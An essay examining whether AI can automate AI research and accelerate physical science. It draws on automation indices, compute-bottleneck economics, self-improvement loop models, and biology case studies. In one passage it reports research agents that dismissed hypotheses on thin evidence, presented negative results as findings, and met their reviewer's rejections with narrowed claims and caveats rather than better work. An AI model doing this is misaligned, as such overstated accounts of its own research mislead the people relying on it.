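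AI systems are better at some engineering tasks than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked at the test results that developers publish with new models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

AI systems also show some signs of improving judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But an idea can be rated highly and still fail when someone tries it. And making separate decisions well does not show that a model can choose a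 question, notice days later that its approach has failed, and start again.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the company sorted this research into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September that the share of the work Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

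The rise is steep, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares, not the tasks or their individual ratings. Weighting by staff time also hides differences in importance, because a decision such as which model to train next may take very little staff time and still determine the value of all the other work.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a person in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they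 could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful attempt.

According to the same post, high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the text the agents produce. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers are running more experiments than before, but OpenAI also has much more computing power than it did in 2025, so agents may not be the main reason for the increase.

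The size of the speed-up is even less certain. In one survey, engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a risk report that Anthropic published in February, warns that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

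### Two research questions that defeated the agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects instead of separate tasks. An agent tried to answer the central questions of two papers without seeing them. The papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not have found the answers on the web. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers.

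One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has received data unlike its training data. Solving the second would be a modest step towards systems that can detect when they are extrapolating.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question they had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web and several AI reviewers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the paper on personas a 2 ("reject") and the paper on tabular data a 1 ("strong reject").

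The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and a human had to fix only one software bug. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, rejected the hypotheses, and presented the negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the tabular model and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

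The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents began with roughly the ideas an expert would have, so a shortage of ideas does not seem to explain these failures. They misjudged how much evidence they needed to reject an idea and when to change course. Opus 4.7 had a similar weakness in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it settled quickly on one theory and kept acting on it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this poor judgement, a lack of creativity or being locked into a belief.

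If AI reviewers could grade open-ended projects reliably, reinforcement learning might improve an agent's judgement, just as it improves its mathematics. The experiment cannot show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked equally good.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, but nobody has published such a test of GPT-6 Astra or later models. It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving well-defined scores, these agents could contribute a lot despite failing both tests.

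### When computing power sets the limit

Even an unlimited number of good researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The bottleneck in AI research could therefore be computing power rather than the ability to extrapolate.

A standard formula in economics shows how one input can hold back the other. Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, whether human or automated, and Y the research output. Then

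Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r),

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The number r determines how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, output has a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

Suppose that a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = 1. With L = 1, output is also 1. With 100 times as much labour,

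Y = (0.5 + 0.5/100)^(−1) = 1.98.

A million times as much labour would still leave output just below 2. The extra researchers can design better experiments, but they have to share the same machines. The table shows the effect of the same hundredfold increase at other values of σ, with a and K unchanged.

| Elasticity σ | r | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
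| Close to 0 | Very negative | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | About 35 | None |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the version with σ = 1 for technology in general. It gives labour a weight of 0.7, its approximate share of spending on research and development. A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by about 25. This formula rules out a ceiling, so the result is not evidence of whether AI research has one.

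Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, σ is 2. Their first model gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute fairly easily.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

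The two estimates use the same data but differ in what they assume the companies are buying. A unit of compute became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. If researchers need such experiments, the companies were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not do without these experiments.

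The data are too weak to decide between the models. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. A different fixed proportion would not affect the estimates, but one that changed over time could make both wrong. When they calculated compute prices differently, even the first estimate fell to 0.89, which implies a ceiling.

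Research on the history of training methods supports the second model to some extent. According to Tadepalli's summary, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed only about 2.6. An agent that tests its ideas on small models could easily overlook the scale-dependent changes. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have mainly found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. With fixed compute, researchers might look for different improvements.

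OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that compute is scarce in practice. When new security rules restricted work on Astra, the number of chips devoted to it fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

However, the compute constraint depends partly on extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size is enough to predict the full-size result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed, but an AI that predicted these results better would increase it.

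Good judgement about which ideas to test saves compute. Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed changes is valuable and a laboratory can test ten a day. It will need about 100 days on average to find one. A researcher who could dismiss nine out of ten bad proposals without testing them would need about ten days with the same machines. So if AI agents judge unfamiliar ideas poorly, they will need more compute to make the same progress, and an apparent shortage of chips may be partly due to poor extrapolation.

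### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce even better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

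In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. One is the return on research, which is the growth in the efficiency of training methods divided by the growth in research effort. They estimate it at 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. Another is how much more efficient training improves a model's capabilities, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

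The middle number, how much each index point adds to research effort, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which is 16 points ahead. If engineers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's survey suggests, each point added about 9%. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain in productivity. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the amount each point adds is rising.

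A loop below the threshold still matters. At 9% per point, it has about 60% of the strength it needs. In a simplified version, each improvement leads to another 60% as large, then to one 36% as large, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5

times the original improvement. AI would more than double the effect of growth in researchers and chips, but progress would slow again if that growth stopped.

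The estimate measures how much research gets done, so it does not depend directly on whether the agents extrapolate. Engineering counts as much as a new idea if it raises output equally. Novelty matters indirectly, because agents may help with some kinds of improvement and not others. Suppose that training consists of two processes that initially use equal resources, and agents reduce what one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total only falls by about half. Such progress can look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then stall.

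Tadepalli obtains a more balanced result by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The older models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one, so they imply that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, even if AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, research is eventually limited by how fast people finish the rest.

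If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply research capacity by at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If Claude could do 26% of tasks without any help, this limit would be about 2.2 at Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61. If tasks could not make up for one another at all, it would be 1.35. A rating of "leads" under human supervision is weaker than doing the work without help, so Anthropic's index does not suggest that AI has already multiplied its research many times over.

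A self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to grow faster than research inputs have grown, after an adjustment for σ for capability. Each estimate must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The ranges reflect conflicting studies, and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

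The capability estimate also depends on an assumption about novelty. In this estimate, which uses METR's time horizons, an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. Choosing a research direction is therefore no harder for the AI than a programming task of the same length. Each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The failed papers on personas and tabular data are evidence against the assumption, since the agents completed days of engineering but made basic errors of judgement within the first few hours.

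### What the forecasts assume

Some researchers expect that by 2028 AI will automate projects that take people months. Extending the same trend gives about that date. A horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would have to double a little over four times to reach 320 hours, or two months of full-time work. At four to seven months per doubling, it would get there between late 2027 and late 2028. The calculation assumes that progress on software tasks with clear measures of success carries over to projects without them.

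In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works under human supervision. Clark's system would have to recognize for itself when a research question isn't worth pursuing, because no human would be checking its work. How much extrapolation this takes depends on the successor. Training a larger model by a known method is mostly engineering, but inventing a new way to learn may require more extrapolation.

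Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps for lack of energy or chips, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. In the second, people still choose the direction, and AI makes them so productive that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. This could happen even if AI never extrapolates as well as people do. But someone has to check the agents' work, and human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. In the third, AI takes over the whole process, including the parts that now depend on human judgement.

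Politics could interrupt any of these. The same weekend OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration is more likely to be narrow. Agents would rapidly get better at raising measurable scores but remain less effective at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. Scores would then improve faster without producing such models. But they also think that a narrow system pursuing a higher score might come across a method of learning from far less data, or of updating its weights while in use. To find one, agents would have to keep working on a promising idea after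 a discouraging first result, but both agents that ran on Opus 4.8 gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

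## Physical science, where experiments set the pace

A computer can check a formal proof however strange the idea behind it, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a doctor may wait years to find out whether a treatment prolongs life. Outside mathematics and software, a lack of information about the world may therefore limit AI before its reasoning ability does. If so, better extrapolation would do little to speed up most of science.

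### Five limits on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, approached the problem through economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Extra intelligence is similarly worth little where something else is scarce. Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and listed what would still hold them back:

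- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Human society imposes constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
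- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects all of these constraints except the physical laws to loosen over time. For example, an AI could invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or speed up the building of a bigger particle accelerator.

He is optimistic about biology because he thinks more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, that most do not depend on one another, and that many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

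That delay came from a shortage of data as well as of insight. Researchers noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA in 1987. In 2005 others found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and an experiment in 2007 showed that these stretches protect bacteria against those viruses. Hardly any of the sequences needed for the comparison were available in 1990, so even a cleverer biologist could not have made it then.

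People face the same limits, so none of them prevents a system from being superintelligent under Bostrom's definition. The limits do restrict how much it could discover in a given year.

### Why faster thinking saves so little time

Suppose that developing a treatment takes R rounds of trials. Each trial lasts e years, a human team needs d years to interpret the result and plan the next one, and an AI does that thinking s times as fast. The total time is

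R × (e + d/s).

The table assumes one-year trials and half a year of human thought per round.

| Rounds of trials | Thinking speed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Human | 9 years |
| 6 | 100 times human | 6 years and 11 days |
| 3 | Human | 4 years and 6 months |
| 3 | 100 times human | 3 years and 5 days |

Six rounds of year-long trials would take at least six years even if thinking took no time, whereas a slow team that needed only three rounds would finish in four and a half. Beyond thinking faster, an AI can shorten the project only by learning more from each trial, choosing better treatments to test, or making the trials shorter. A blood test that reliably predicted survival could replace years of waiting, but researchers would first need long trials to show that its predictions were reliable.

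### How far prediction can replace observation

Kaj Sotala examined the limits of prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He discusses an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks that uncertainty accumulates so quickly that intelligence has a ceiling. In a chaotic system, a small error of measurement ε grows until it reaches a size E at which the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every D days, the forecast lasts for

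D × log₂(E/ε)

days. With D = 2, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Better reasoning about the same measurements would not extend it beyond this limit.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best participants outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, although they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects.

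The contest scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% gets 0.5. After a year, the best forecasters scored 0.25, about what they would get by giving the eventual outcome a 65% probability every time. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57%. A year later, the best had improved to 0.07, equivalent to about 81%. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

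These forecasters did better with less information, so reasoning can partly make up for missing observations. But an earlier study by Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, which may be impossible for anyone to get right.

Sotala also reviews how people become experts, and finds that they need a field with stable regularities and quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get both, but intelligence analysts may never find out whether they were right. An AI that learns by practice would have the same difficulty. Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice. However, better political forecasts are weak evidence that an AI could predict, say, the side effects of a new drug.

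### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

The best-known case of prediction replacing laboratory work is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

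DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where experimenters have deposited their results since 1971. At their average pace over those 50 years, they would have needed nearly 60,000 years to determine 200 million structures. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, so it relies on decades of DNA sequencing as well.

AlphaFold therefore supports both sides. Reasoning alone had not solved the problem before the measurements existed, but a good model trained on them could make more than a thousand useful predictions for each measured structure. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, where it has to extrapolate further. Most fields of science have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so researchers would have to collect the data first.

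### Laboratories where AI helps choose the experiments

An AI that chooses experiments can help collect that data. Inc. Russia describes several such projects from Anthropic's first report on Claude in drug development. In one, the biotechnology company BigHat Biosciences connected Claude to its automated laboratory's data system. Claude proposed changes to two antibody fragments, and the laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks, or 14 a day. Some bound their targets more than ten times as strongly as the originals.

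Another company, Divergence Labs, wants to remove a molecule that triggers food allergies from immune cells. Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants in a month, mostly on its own. The first tests found 20 that removed the molecule, including three that did so better than a standard drug. Claude could generate designs far faster than it could predict which ones would work, so laboratory tests were still needed to select them.

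Anthropic's biologists used Claude to study vaults, hollow particles found in the thousands in animal and plant cells. Claude searched a database of 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found them in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. It then helped choose 44 genes to test. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), 15 of these produced soluble protein that the team could purify, and seven formed vault-like particles. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments.

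Claude also helped cut the purification of vaults from three days to 90 minutes, which shortens the experiment itself. It built a structural model from microscope images in 34 hours instead of several weeks.

Outside biologists were more impressed by the laboratory results than by the search. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University, who thought the work relied on traditional experiments at least as much as on AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and now advises the project, found it hard to tell how much was due to Claude and how much to the company's money. Nobody yet knows what vaults do, and mice that lack the main vault protein have no obvious health problems.

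### From a promising molecule to patients

Even when AI speeds up the design of a drug, testing it in people takes years. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib, one of the most advanced drugs designed with AI, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. It had begun testing the drug in people by early 2022. In 2025 it published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients, in which those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but establishing that the drug works will take larger and longer trials.

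Mithril Medicine, which is developing treatments for two rare muscular dystrophies, has had a similar experience. Its founder and only employee used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. If the results hold up, human trials could begin no earlier than the end of 2028.

AI can also reduce some of the delay caused by regulation. Inc. Russia reports that at the drug company Enveda, Claude wrote a first draft of a regulatory document in four hours, compared with about three months by hand. That saves time between trials but does not change how long patients take to respond to a drug.

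### The enzyme system of September 2026

Some fields already have more data than anyone has examined. Databases of genetic sequences double in size about every four years, and Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that researchers lack the capacity to look through them. They used Claude to search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

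In 21 hours, about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for such work. One agent, reading the DNA beside a known enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats and a gene for an unfamiliar protein. CRISPR has similarly arranged repeats. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary search programs look for features specified in advance, so they miss anomalies like this one.

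On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the system, named ART, as a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". By then the team had looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded the RNA that bacteria produced during infection by one of these viruses. The data included many small RNA molecules from the repeats. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that Anthropic's scientists had also obtained similar molecules by putting the repeats into another bacterium. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that the system can edit genes. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, when biologists had seen its repeats but did not know what they were for.

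Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found them in 2022 and later identified the RNA molecules from the same experiment. He had not published this work but had uploaded drafts to Claude. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic's model drew on the drafts, and he does not accuse the company of taking them deliberately. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

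Mestre also objects to calling the discovery autonomous. He told the Anadolu news agency that experts had already narrowed the problem to one kind of enzyme and prepared the data (Sabah, *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası*, 2026).

Records of the agents' work show Claude recognizing the repeats in the DNA itself, which is evidence against simple recall, though knowledge of Mestre's drafts could still have influenced what it considered interesting. Outsiders cannot yet compare his unpublished results with Anthropic's. If his account is right, a human group had reached the same finding first, and Claude's contribution was mainly speed. Even so, the case shows that science doesn't always have to wait for new measurements, because the RNA data had been public since 2022 and few people had looked at them with this system in mind.

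### Training a model only on the past

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI can make a discovery from information that people already had. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes his plan, in which developers would give a model nothing discovered after 1911 and check whether it could work out for itself a theory like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would count success as AGI. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he has also said that AI must produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own and that solving an existing one is not enough, so the Riemann proof would not meet his standard.

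General relativity is a good choice for the test because reasoning seems to have been the main obstacle. Physicists in 1911 already had special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. But choosing 1911 gives the model a head start, since Einstein had published his idea linking gravity to acceleration in 1907. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by about half the amount his final theory predicts. Astronomers could not confirm the larger figure until the eclipse of 1919, so a model that passed the test would still have needed new observations to find out whether it was right.

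The test is hard to carry out because so little old text survives in digital form. Researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of language models for studying the past, and trained the one with a 1913 cutoff on about 80 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model trained on more than 500 times as many. If a model as small as the 1913 one failed to discover relativity, we would learn little, because a modern model trained on so little text would also do badly at physics.

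Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. A scan of a book from 1890 may include a modern introduction, and a catalogue may give the wrong date for a reprint. Even with clean data, experimenters can supply much of the discovery themselves because they know the answer. They might ask the model to consider whether gravity is a property of space, or pick the best of a thousand replies.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests using a recent discovery that should not yet be in the model's training data. Developers could then train on almost all existing text, which solves the problem of scarcity but makes leakage harder to rule out. As the enzyme dispute shows, researchers discuss discoveries with colleagues, and now with AI systems, long before they publish them.

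### Trading experiments for better predictions

Even if experiments limit the pace of physical science, better extrapolation lets a scientist reach an answer with fewer of them. Suppose a disease has 1,024 equally likely possible causes, and each experiment takes a year and answers one yes-or-no question. Testing the causes one at a time would take about 500 years on average. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining causes, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If knowledge of other diseases first narrows the list to eight plausible causes, the scientist needs only three such experiments.

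Good experimental design cuts the time from 500 years to ten, and extrapolation cuts it to three. The scientist extrapolates by assuming that what holds for known diseases also holds for this one. If the true cause is among the 1,016 she dismissed, she will have spent three years testing the wrong ones. Money can sometimes replace either skill. A laboratory that could run ten suitable experiments side by side would finish in a year without predicting anything.

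Antibody design already shows signs of this exchange. Patrick Collison writes in *Arc Discoveries* that a method called Germinal succeeds with up to 22% of its designs, so a laboratory can test a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. At that rate, 12 candidates give a 95% chance of at least one success. If only one design in a thousand worked, the laboratory would need about 3,000 for the same chance. Typical savings will be smaller, because 22% is Germinal's best result. Collison co-founded the Arc Institute, which helped develop the method.

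How far reasoning can replace experiments depends on the field. In the search for ART, much of the evidence already existed, so the ability to recognize something unfamiliar could save years. In particle physics, two theories may predict the same result for every measurement made so far, in which case even perfect reasoning cannot show which is correct. In medicine, better predictions can reduce the number of drugs that fail, but regulators will still require a trial of the one that works.
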